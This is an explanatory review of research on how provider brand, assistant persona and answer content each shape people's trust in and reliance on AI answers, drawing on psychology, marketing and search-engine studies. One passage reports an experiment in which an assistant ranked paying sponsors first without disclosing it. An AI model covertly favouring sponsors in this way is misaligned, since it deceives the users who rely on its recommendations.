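# How much trust in an AI answer comes from the company, the persona and the answer itself

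## What trust in an AI answer consists of and how its parts can be measured

People ask AI assistants about health, money and work, and they can seldom check every answer. They can believe an answer because of the company behind the assistant, the character the assistant presents, or what the answer says and how well it is supported. Psychologists, marketing scholars and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied all three, often in experiments that vary one and hold the others constant.

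Suppose a person taking the blood thinner warfarin asks an AI assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The assistant says it is, at the usual dose, which is wrong because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Three groups of people then read this same answer. The first group sees it under the name of a famous technology company, the second under an unknown name, and the third under the same unknown name but with the assistant presented as a nurse. If more people would take the ibuprofen in the first group than in the second, the company's name caused the difference, since nothing else on the screen differed. If more would take it in the third group than in the second, the nurse persona was the cause.

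### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a source when a wrong answer would harm them. This definition draws on organisational research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. The paper distinguished trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, but they don't trust him with it. By the same reasoning, a patient who relies on a chatbot's answer about warfarin is trusting it, while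 someone who asks it for a limerick is hardly trusting it at all.

Trustworthiness is how far the source deserves that trust, whatever people think of it. Mayer and colleagues traced it to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a company may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. In their example, a would-be mentor may know the profession and have a reputation for honesty, but a junior employee may still not confess a mistake to her because he has no reason to think she would protect him. A kind mentor who does not know whom in the company to tell about the mistake could damage his career while meaning well.

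These qualities need some adjustment before they fit a commercial chatbot, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that people see as acting with a will of its own. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted the three to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose covers the designers' goodwill, so someone who has only dealt with the machine may still be forming a view of the people who made it.

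Lee and See define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable, and they treat reliance as a behaviour. They link the two with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to acts if circumstances allow. People rely on an AI answer when they accept it, act on it or skip checking it, however they rate it. A patient who rates the ibuprofen answer six out of seven but then rings a pharmacist to check it has not relied on it.

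Calibrated trust is high where the source is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Good trust also needs what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that differences in capability produce matching differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, describe a failure of specificity in which a person who has seen a chatbot write good poems goes on to rely on it for scientific references.

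For single answers, the closest measure to resolution is quality sensitivity, which is how much more often people accept correct answers than wrong ones. It is a harder test than average calibration. Someone who accepts 80% of the answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time looks well calibrated, but if she picks that 80% at random, she accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones and her quality sensitivity is zero.

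### Company, persona and answer

The provider brand is the name and reputation of the company that makes or offers the AI system. The persona is the character the assistant presents through its name, role, tone, warmth and human likeness. Answer content is what the answer says, whether it is correct and how well it is supported.

In practice the three are hard to separate. "ChatGPT" names both a product and the character that people talk to, and for many users it also carries the reputation of its maker, OpenAI. An experimenter who prints "ChatGPT" above a text changes all of these at once and can't tell which one affected the reader. An attribution label is a statement of who or what produced a text, which the experimenter can change while the text stays the same. A label that gave the assistant a neutral name and varied only the stated maker would better isolate the company's effect. Even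 then, one assistant can have two brands, as when a bank puts its own name on a chatbot that runs on another firm's model.

Persona and content also overlap, because a warmer tone needs different words. A workable rule is to count claims and evidence as content and manner as persona, then check that the claims stayed the same when the manner changed. Citations are hard to classify under this rule, because a reference that doesn't support the claim makes an answer look better without adding to its content. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, cites earlier experiments in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak.

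Two terms describe how a name might affect people's judgement of an answer. Trust transfer occurs when trust in one thing, such as a company, extends to something people associate with it, such as its chatbot. A halo effect occurs when a good general impression raises ratings of specific qualities the rater has not checked, so that an answer seems clearer and better sourced under a famous name than without it. Neither happens automatically. Lee and See cite workplace research in which trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on perceived support and justice, so people can evidently think well of a firm but poorly of the person who represents it.

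Trust can also come from a role. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because the title is backed by education and regulation. An assistant presented as a nurse uses the title without having the training or the licence.

### Separating the parts by experiment

The three screens of the warfarin case leave gaps. All of them carry the wrong answer, so they cannot reveal whether people would tell it from a right one, and none of them combines the famous name with the nurse. A full factorial experiment crosses every option with every other: known or unknown brand, nurse or plain assistant, correct or wrong answer, eight versions in all. The results then fit a sum:

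*acceptance = baseline + brand + persona + content quality + their interactions*

Acceptance is the share of people who accept the answer, and the baseline is its average over all eight versions. Each further term raises or lowers a version's acceptance from the baseline, in percentage points. An interaction exists when the effect of one part depends on another, for example when a famous name raises acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones.

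This example leaves out persona to keep the arithmetic simple. The invented figures below show a result for an unknown brand and three possible results for a known one.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Quality sensitivity | Average brand effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown brand | 70% | 50% | 20 points | – |
| Known brand, flat bonus | 80% | 60% | 20 points | +10 points |
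| Known brand, sharper reading | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0 points |
| Known brand, duller reading | 80% | 70% | 10 points | +15 points |

With the flat bonus, the known name adds 10 percentage points to acceptance whatever the quality of the answer. From a baseline of 65%, brand moves acceptance 5 points up or down, and content moves it 10 points up or down. Adding these effects gives the acceptance rate in all four cells, with no interaction. We would expect this pattern if reputation carried over regardless of quality.

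With sharper reading, the company's name raises trust in correct answers by 10 points and lowers trust in wrong ones by 10. The average brand effect is zero, so a researcher who reported only that average would conclude that the brand does not matter, even though quality sensitivity, the gap in trust between correct and wrong answers, has doubled from 20 points to 40. The third result is the worrying one, because there the name raises trust most in wrong answers.

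An experiment that used only correct answers would find a gain of 10 points in all three cases and could not tell them apart.

The averages also assume that half the answers are wrong, as experimenters often arrange. If nine in ten were correct, the brand that makes people read more sharply would be 8 points ahead. The results also depend on the scale. Statisticians often analyse acceptance as odds, and on that scale the flat bonus is not quite the same for correct and wrong answers. The odds of accepting a correct answer are 2.7 times those of accepting a wrong one under the known name, and 2.3 times under the unknown name. A small interaction can therefore appear or disappear depending on the scale used. A reversal, where the name raises acceptance of correct answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones, remains on any such scale.

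People who show these patterns are not necessarily being foolish. Outside the laboratory, a well-known company's assistant may be right more often, so a reader who cannot check an answer would be sensible to rely on the company's name. The experiment deliberately removes this link between name and accuracy by putting both names on the same text.

It also needs random assignment, in which chance decides who sees which version. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in medical knowledge, age and general willingness to trust, so a difference in acceptance must come from the version or from luck, which statistical tests can estimate. Customers in a company's survey weren't randomly assigned to its product, and trusting people may have been more likely to choose a famous one.

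In a between-subjects design each person sees one version, while in a within-subjects design each person sees several and serves as their own comparison. The within-subjects design needs fewer participants, but seeing one version can affect how people respond to the next. Anyone who reads the ibuprofen answer twice under two company names will guess what the study is about. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, chose a between-subjects design for this kind of reason when they tested ways for an assistant to adapt to its user's trust. Scharowski and colleagues combined elements of both designs. Each of their 1,485 participants watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The researchers randomly assigned which machine performed well and which failed, so nobody saw the same machine do both.

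Researchers then measure how large a difference is, separately from whether luck could explain it. For acceptance, the simplest effect size is the gap in percentage points. For ratings, researchers often use Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), people read about a medical diagnosis app that had served them well or badly. Average trust was 4.66 out of 7 in one group and 2.66 in the other, with a spread of just over one point in each. This gives a d of 1.9, which is so large that most people in the first group would score above nearly everyone in the second.

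Another measure, eta squared, is the share of the total variation in scores that is associated with one factor. By the rule of thumb Scharowski and colleagues use, 0.01 is small and 0.14 is large. Their experiment tested trust in a chatbot and a vehicle. The chatbot that answered correctly scored 4.57 out of 7 for trust, and the one that answered wrongly scored 2.00. Across both machines, good or bad performance had an eta squared of 0.45. The type of machine had an eta squared of less than 0.01, although with 2,970 ratings even an effect this small was statistically significant.

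These figures don't prove that content outweighs everything else. The failing chatbot told its viewers that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Few patients can recognize a wrong answer about warfarin that easily. Participants in the study by McGrath and colleagues read how the system had performed last time, without judging an answer themselves. That information is closer to a reputation than to content.

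### What trust questionnaires measure

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires, usually a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system has integrity", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". The scores reflect respondents' attitudes towards the system. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that the field often confuses measuring these attitudes with measuring the properties of a system that would justify trusting it.

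Validating a scale means collecting evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Scharowski and colleagues first examined the individual items, then tested whether the answers group together as theory predicts. Next they checked whether answers to items meant to measure the same thing were consistent, and whether the scores relate as expected to similar measures, such as positive and negative mood. Finally, they tested whether the scores change when the system gets better or worse. The scale passed most of these tests. Answers to related items were highly consistent, and trust scores were far higher for the systems that worked.

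The scale's weak point was that it treated trust and distrust as two ends of one line. Jian and colleagues had reported correlations near −0.95 between the two, but Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70. A two-factor model fitted their data clearly better than a one-factor model, though one of the fit indices still missed its target. They advise against averaging all twelve items. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept the single average because the items are closely correlated. Both teams admit that the second factor may be an artefact, since all the distrust items are negatively worded and people answer negative statements differently.

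The dispute matters in practice when measuring trust in company names. A person may think a famous firm is highly competent but suspect its motives. If those two judgments are averaged, her score falls in the middle of the scale, close to that of someone who has never heard of the firm and has no opinion.

The scale's wording also makes it hard to separate brand, persona and content. One item reads "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output", so a respondent who distrusts the company's aims and one who doubts the answer can give the same rating. The item closest to brand recognition is "I am familiar with the system". McGrath and colleagues found it the weakest of the twelve, correlating with the rest at only 0.33 to 0.39. Familiarity with a system was therefore largely distinct from trust in it, at least in those invented scenarios.

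McGrath and colleagues also shortened the scale to three items for studies that must measure trust repeatedly. Respondents rate how confident they feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. None of the items mentions honesty, yet the short score fell sharply (d = 1.9) when the assistant had put paying sponsors at the top of its list without saying so. A low score on the short form therefore does not show whether people doubt the assistant's skill or its good faith. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) argues more broadly that existing instruments often measure only whether a system functions reliably and miss the relationship people form with a conversational one.

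One remedy is to ask by name about each thing a person might trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants who saw a human advisor working with an AI assistant rated the advisor, the assistant and the team separately. The same approach would work for a company, its assistant and the assistant's answer.

### When ratings and reliance part ways

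McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores predicted people's stated intention to follow the system better than age, education or a general tendency to trust machines did. They acknowledge that intending to follow a system is not the same as following it. Their participants also gave both ratings within minutes of each other, about a system they had only read about, and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is close in meaning to "I can trust the system".

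How much people rely on a machine depends on more than trust. Lee and See name workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the machine and the person's confidence in their own skill, and conclude that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI systems shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but still relied on them heavily. Social barriers kept them from asking human experts, whom they trusted more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence on automation and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who trust a machine more do not necessarily depend on it more.

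Srinivasan and Thomason report nearly the opposite. Their participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they decided alone, saw the AI's answer, decided again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The rating correlated strongly (0.80 to 0.95) with whether they switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

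The two findings are compatible. Patton and Wickens compared people with one another, which is often a poor guide to what one person will do next. Srinivasan and Thomason took the rating moments before the decision and asked only whether the AI helps with this task. They also pooled all decisions made at the same trust level before correlating, which hides variation among individuals and raises the correlation. They did not assign trust at random, so participants who knew less may have both trusted more and switched more. A survey rating of a company is therefore weak evidence of what its users will do with a given answer, and a rating of the assistant taken during a task is better evidence.

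Recording the decision itself is better still, though the choice of measure matters here too. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found several measures in use.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's answer | Whether the answer was correct, and whether the person already agreed |
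| Switch fraction | Initial decisions that the person changes after seeing the answer | Whether the change was for the better |
| Over-reliance | Wrong answers that people accept | What they thought beforehand |
| Under-reliance | Correct answers that people reject | What they thought beforehand |
| Relative AI reliance | People who start out wrong and move to the AI's correct answer | Cases of agreement at the start |
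| Relative self-reliance | People who start out right and hold out against a wrong answer | Cases of agreement at the start |

Suppose a patient already believed that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin, and still believes it after reading an AI answer that wrongly says so. She counts towards over-reliance, even though neither the company's name nor a nurse persona changed her mind. A brand experiment needs to find patients who knew the combination was unsafe but accepted the wrong answer, and only relative self-reliance isolates them. To measure it, researchers must record a decision before the AI's answer appears, as 20 of the 22 studies did. This makes the studies somewhat less realistic, because many people ask an assistant when they have no answer of their own. Logs of real conversations avoid that problem, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, they record what users say next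 and largely miss their private beliefs and later decisions.

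## Brand and source credibility research before AI chatbots

### The same article under different names

In the "prestige" studies of the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists attached different names to the same statement and asked people whether they agreed with it. People usually agreed more when the name was prestigious. Because they could see the name as they answered, some of them may only have been deferring to it for the moment. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, wanted to know whether a name changes what people think when later questions don't mention it.

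Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles on current disputes, with an author or magazine named at the end of each. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it credited to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a seemingly unrelated opinion poll five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The poll had also asked about submarines, so they could see which students changed their minds.

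Under the trusted names, opinion moved towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases, after subtracting the cases where it moved away, compared with 6.6% under the distrusted names. Hovland and Weiss described the reaction to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". The students learned the facts about equally well either way, getting 84% of the quiz questions right under the trusted names and 82% under the distrusted names.

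Results for individual sources varied widely around the averages. Oppenheimer's name moved a net 36% of opinions, while *Pravda*'s moved none. On the future of cinemas, though, a gossip columnist whom only 21% of students trusted shifted slightly more opinion than the business magazine *Fortune* (17% against 13%). The main analysis also covers only the 61 students who attended all three sessions, and the overall result rests on a net 28 changes of opinion under the trusted names and 8 under the distrusted ones.

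The experiment had no version without a named source, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name raised belief or *Pravda*'s lowered it. Hovland and Weiss pointed this out and leaned towards the second explanation. An unknown AI company is more like an unnamed source than like *Pravda*, so the 16-point gap is a poor guide to how much more people would believe a famous company than an unknown one.

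Four weeks later, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the delayed rise the sleeper effect. Most students could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that people only have to stop thinking of the source when the subject comes up, even if they still remember it. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some participants of the speaker before measuring their opinions again, and the difference between sources returned among those participants.

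Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) obtained it reliably when people learned about the bad source only after reading the message, the order Hovland and Weiss had used. Chatbot users normally see the assistant's name before the answer, so they may not come to believe a distrusted assistant's answer more over time in the same way. The fading influence of a trusted name is simpler to explain, because people forget the arguments that persuaded them. Experiments that measure belief right after reading will therefore tend to overstate how long a trusted name helps, though this matters little for immediate decisions, such as whether to take ibuprofen tonight.

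### Motive and ability to check

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the early 1980s, explains why a name sometimes matters a lot and sometimes hardly at all. Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to a message's arguments. People judge the message mostly on its merits when they have both the motive and the ability to think about those arguments. Otherwise, they rely on cues that are easier to use, such as who is speaking.

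Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested how having a personal stake in an issue changes what persuades people. Students heard a proposal that their university should require all final-year students to take a comprehensive exam. Some heard that the exam might start the next year, when they would have to take it, and others that it might start in ten years. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and the source, which was either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

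Chaiken (1980) found the same division when she varied likability instead of expertise. Her participants read two or six arguments from a communicator who had come across as pleasant or unpleasant. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's manner made no difference. The others changed their opinions more when the communicator was pleasant, and the number of arguments made no difference. In this report's terms, low involvement increased the effect of the persona and reduced that of the content.

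People who care about an answer can still be swayed by its source if they lack the knowledge to evaluate what it says. The warfarin patient cares a great deal, but she knows no pharmacology, so she has little except the source to judge by. A pharmacist reading the same answer has both the motivation and the knowledge to evaluate it.

Even able and motivated readers can rely on the source when the message is ambiguous. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave people a description of a telephone answering machine, supposedly from either the testing magazine *Consumer Reports* or a discount store's sales material. When the task was unimportant, readers judged the product mostly by the source. When the task was important and the description was clearly favourable or unfavourable, they judged it by the description. But when the task was important and the description was mixed, the source affected how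 they interpreted the description, so it influenced their judgment even though they read carefully. A chatbot's answer to a hard question is often mixed too, with some points for and some against.

### A reputation the firm could lose

Marketing scholars and economists have offered a reason why even careful readers might trust a name. Buyers often can't judge quality before they buy, while the seller knows it well. Tülin Erdem and Joffre Swait (1998) treated the brand as a signal that helps close this gap. The signal is credible because the firm has spent years and money building the brand and would lose that investment by breaking its promises. A credible brand leads people to expect better quality and see less risk in buying, and it saves them the time and expense of finding out more.

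Erdem and Swait fitted this account to survey answers about juice and jeans. In a later study of six product categories (2004), they found that credibility affected choice more when buyers were more uncertain about the product, and that the trustworthiness part of credibility, whether the firm delivers what it promises, mattered more than expertise. Surveys like these can't fully establish the direction of cause, because people who already like a brand may describe it as credible.

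The economic argument comes down to a comparison. A firm that cuts a corner gains *g*. Customers find out with probability *p*, and the firm then loses future business worth *L*. It pays to stay honest when

*g < p × L*

If skipping a safety check saves $1 million and exposure would cost $20 million, the firm has a reason to do the check only when the chance of exposure is above 5%. The company's name is a useful signal as long as the chance of exposure (*p*) and the resulting loss (*L*) are large, but for a single AI answer, *p* is the one more likely to be too small. A juice drinker notices sour juice, but a patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may never connect the bleeding with something a chatbot told her, and neither may her doctor. So a company's name should be more informative about mistakes that users discover and complain about than about mistakes nobody traces. It should also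 be more informative about the average answer than about any particular one, since a single error among millions of answers puts little of the firm's reputation at risk.

### How far a name should move belief

We can calculate whether a reader is wrong to trust a provider's name. Suppose she thinks provider A's assistant is right 90% of the time and provider B's 60%. She reads an answer and notices an apparent flaw, such as a dose that looks odd. Suppose also that such flaws appear in 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

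Of 100 answers from A, 90 are right and 18 of those show the flaw, while 10 are wrong and 6 of those show it. So 18 of the 24 answers with the flaw are right, and her belief should fall from 90% to 75%. Of 100 answers from B, 60 are right and 12 of those show the flaw, while 40 are wrong and 24 of those show it. Only 12 of the 36 answers with the flaw are right, so her belief should fall from 60% to 33%.

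She can get the same result faster by using Bayes' rule with odds. The flaw is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, so finding it cuts the odds that the answer is right to a third of what they were. The odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 for A, and from 3:2 to 1:2 for B. Finding no flaw doubles the odds, because 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones don't have it.

| | Belief before reading | After finding no flaw | After finding the flaw |
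|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| Provider B | 60% | 75% | 33% |

She can hold very different beliefs about an identical text without making a mistake. A brand effect on identical text is therefore not in itself evidence of bias, even if the effect changes with the quality of the answer. The gap between A and B is 20 points when the answer looks clean and 42 points when it looks flawed, but the odds for A are six times the odds for B in both cases.

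The same beliefs can produce opposite patterns in her decisions, depending on how sure she needs to be before she acts. Suppose she acts on an answer whenever she is at least 70% sure of it. She then accepts everything from A, flawed or not, so her quality sensitivity for A is zero. From B she accepts only answers without the flaw, which are 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so her sensitivity for B is 40 points. To an experimenter, A's famous name would seem to make people stop reading. If the stakes rise and she needs to be 80% sure, she accepts A's answers only when they look clean and rejects all of B's. The famous name now seems to make her read more carefully. To call either pattern an error, the experimenter would have to know what she believed about each provider and how much a wrong answer would harm her.

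At the lower threshold, she even has a reason not to look for such flaws in A's answers, because finding one would not change what she does.

She can make real mistakes in three other ways. A's reputation may be undeserved. If A is right only 60% of the time, she is 75% sure of flawed answers when she should be 33% sure. She may also ignore the flaw and stay 90% sure. Or she may apply a reputation A deserves in one subject to another, such as by using the 90% from general questions for drug interactions, where A does much worse.

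### When the name is counted twice

Readers can also go wrong by letting the name change how bad the flaw looks. The reader above already used A's reputation to set her starting point. If she also treats the odd dose as only half as telling as it really is because the answer comes from A, she divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. She then ends at 86% instead of 75%, because the reputation has raised her belief twice, the second time through the halo effect.

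Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on physique also tended to rate him highly on intelligence, leadership and character, more consistently than those traits could plausibly go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) demonstrated the effect experimentally by filming a lecturer with a foreign accent in two interviews, one warm and one cold. Students who saw the warm interview found his accent and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. People who say in a survey that a company's name doesn't affect how they judge an answer may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

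In 1951, Hovland and Weiss asked students whether each author's conclusion "was justified by the facts he presented". Everyone read the same facts and conclusion, under either a trusted or a distrusted name. Among students who already agreed with the article, 71.7% said it was justified under a trusted name and 51.2% under a distrusted one. Among the rest, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Their summary compares 71.7% with 36.7%, which overstates the name's effect because that gap also includes the effect of the students' earlier opinions, which made about as much difference as the name.

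A Bayesian reader could defend some of this. The students also judged whether each article was fair or one-sided, and someone who doesn't know the subject has good reason to suspect *Pravda* of leaving things out. Their answers to the question about the conclusion are harder to defend, because whether the stated facts support the conclusion doesn't depend on the source. An experiment on AI answers could likewise ask separately whether the answer is true and whether its reasons support it, since a name may reasonably affect only the first judgement.

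### Trust that moves from one thing to another

A company can be famous for one product and new to another. Katherine Stewart (2003) studied a similar situation in online shopping, where people had to decide whether to trust sellers they had never dealt with. In her experiment, people trusted an unfamiliar business more when they thought it was similar to, or did business with, one they already trusted. On this account, people transfer little trust between businesses that they think are only weakly connected.

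Research on consumer goods found a similar pattern. Aaker and Keller (1990) asked people about 20 invented products from six well-known brands, such as popcorn from the brewer Heineken. A brand's reputation for quality helped the new product only when people saw some fit between it and what the brand already made.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* suggests that trust in familiar things, including search engines, can carry over to an AI assistant before people have used it. It also cites work in which trust transferred more strongly between similar tasks. If that holds, a search company's name should increase trust in an assistant that answers factual questions more than a phone maker's name would. The effect should be strongest in the first few conversations, before people can judge the assistant by its own record. An assistant's bad answers could also lower trust in its maker,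 which an experiment that measured only trust in the answer would miss.

### Machines as social actors and interfaces as cues

All the theories so far would apply to a magazine, but Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that computers have a further effect because people apply social rules to them, even when they know that computers have no feelings. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when that same computer asked them than when a different computer did, much as they might spare a colleague's feelings face to face. So when a chatbot asks users to rate its answer, their ratings may partly reflect politeness.

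Another experiment from Nass's group tested something closer to a persona label. People watched identical television segments, either on a set described as general or on two sets described as specialists, one for news and one for entertainment. Those who watched on the specialist sets rated the segments more highly. By the same logic, calling an assistant a nurse should raise ratings of its medical answers even if the model is unchanged.

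Sundar and Nass (2000) told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. The interaction was the same for both groups, but they responded differently, which suggests that people using a computer do not ordinarily think about whoever made it. If the same is true of chatbots, the persona should matter more than the company during a conversation, and the company should matter most before it begins, when people choose which assistant to use.

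S. Shyam Sundar's MAIN model (2008) extends the argument to every part of an interface. MAIN stands for modality (text, sound or picture), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each can supply a cue that triggers a rule of thumb. A company logo might trigger "experts can be trusted", and a visibly automated source might trigger "machines are unbiased". The same cue can help or hurt depending on the question, so an automated source may reassure someone asking about arithmetic but seem out of place to someone asking about bereavement.

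The model's weakness is that it has many rules but little guidance on which one applies when they conflict, so researchers can fit it to most results after the fact. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* criticises both approaches for treating trust as a more or less mindless response to cues.

### Beer and search results under different labels

Consumer researchers can separate the effect of a brand name from the effect of the product by removing the label. Allison and Uhl (1964) gave more than 300 regular beer drinkers bottles to take home, first without labels and then with them. Without labels, the drinkers generally could not tell the brands apart and did not prefer the brand they usually drank. When the bottles were labelled, ratings rose and drinkers favoured their own brand.

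The comparison between beer and AI answers is limited because a drinker benefits if a label makes the beer more enjoyable, but a company's name on an AI answer doesn't make it any safer to take ibuprofen with warfarin.

Search engines are a closer precedent, because their users also want information they don't yet have. *Does it matter which search engine is used?* (2017) points out that people usually rely on one engine and know which one they are looking at, so a study that compares engines by name may measure the effect of the brands instead of the quality of the results. Its participants could choose their engine, and all of them used Google. The researchers found that the difference in quality between Google's results and Bing's was too small to explain that loyalty.

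Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009) tested the effect of brand by showing 32 people the same results pages under the names of Google, Yahoo!, MSN Live Search and an engine invented for the study. The pages were for shopping queries such as "camping Mexico" and "laser removal". Average relevance ratings differed by about 25% between the best-rated and worst-rated names. Participants also engaged more with the search when the engine was less well known, which may be because they saw less need to check results from an engine they trusted.

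Yahoo! and Google came out ahead of both MSN Live Search and the invented engine, even though the results were identical. MSN belonged to Microsoft, then one of the best-known companies in the world, so a famous parent company was not enough. People seem to have responded to a reputation for search specifically, as research on trust transfer would predict. The researchers attributed the gap to branding, but some of it may have been reasonable inference, because a reader who has not opened the links has to guess what the pages contain. The study had only 32 participants and a few simple queries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The brand effect also varied by subject area.

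Another group of experiments kept Google's name and changed the order of its results. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, tracked the eyes of American college students as they searched. One group saw Google's normal ranking, a second saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links had less relevant descriptions. When the ranking was worse, they looked more carefully but found the right answer less often.

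*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), by an overlapping team, reports click counts from what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment had 22 participants, none of whom suspected that the search results had been changed. Five outside judges ranked the descriptions by relevance. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two links.

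| Judges' view of the top two links | Clicked only the upper link | Clicked only the lower link | Odds in favour of the upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper more relevant | 34 | 2 | 17 to 1 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 | 5 to 1 |
| Lower more relevant | 15 | 9 | 1.7 to 1 |

Both a link's position and its content affected which one students clicked. When two links were equally relevant, the odds favored the upper one by 5 to 1. Those odds roughly tripled when the upper link was more relevant and fell to about a third when the lower one was. The Bayesian reader treats a provider's name and a flaw in much the same way. The students did read the descriptions, but they usually clicked the top link even when the second had a better description. Their confidence in Google's order had a modest basis, since in the normal ranking the judges preferred the upper link in 36 of the 56 cases where they saw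 a difference. The odds are rough because the clicks came from a small number of students, each of whom contributed several.

Joachims and colleagues conjectured that the students trusted Google to put the best result first, and called this effect "trust bias". Many students may instead have taken the first result that seemed good enough. Eye tracking in an earlier phase, with unaltered rankings, showed that students who clicked the first link had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. Every participant also saw Google's name, so the experiment can't separate trust in Google from a habit of starting at the top. A further test with reversed results under an unknown engine's name would have helped to tell them apart.

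Later evidence on this point is mixed. Glick et al. concluded that a higher rank raises clicks partly by capturing scarce attention, but mainly because people rely on the search engine's reputation instead of the individual website's. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reports experiments with 3,196 people in which higher-ranked results got more clicks but not higher trustworthiness ratings. Both can be right if people trust the engine to choose what they should look at first and then judge the page themselves. Clicks are also a poor measure of trust, since a wrong one wastes only a few seconds.

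The effect may also depend on who is searching. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the three-way design in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Position again had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance was by far the stronger influence on what they clicked. On the reversed pages, about half of the first clicks went to Google's own top result, which was now at the bottom. Finding it took effort, with students spending 38 seconds on a reversed page compared with 17 on a normal one.

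Most of these students were studying library and information management, and some had probably taken courses on searching the web, so they were better able to check results than most people. After each task, the students also rated how relevant the results were. Schultheiß and colleagues count this as an advantage over using outside judges, since relevance depends on the person searching. But someone who has just clicked a result has a motive to call it relevant, which would exaggerate the effect of relevance on what people clicked. With about eight students in each group, the study could detect only large differences between conditions.

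*Misplaced trust?* (2021) tested whether people could recognise which search results a company could have influenced, either by paying for an advertisement or by tuning its page to rank well. People who preferred Google did worse at this than people who preferred other engines, so high trust went together with a weaker ability to notice when it was misplaced. The study suggests that users who know little about search engines may see no reason to distrust Google or to try anything else, so the comparison doesn't show that trusting Google makes people less careful.

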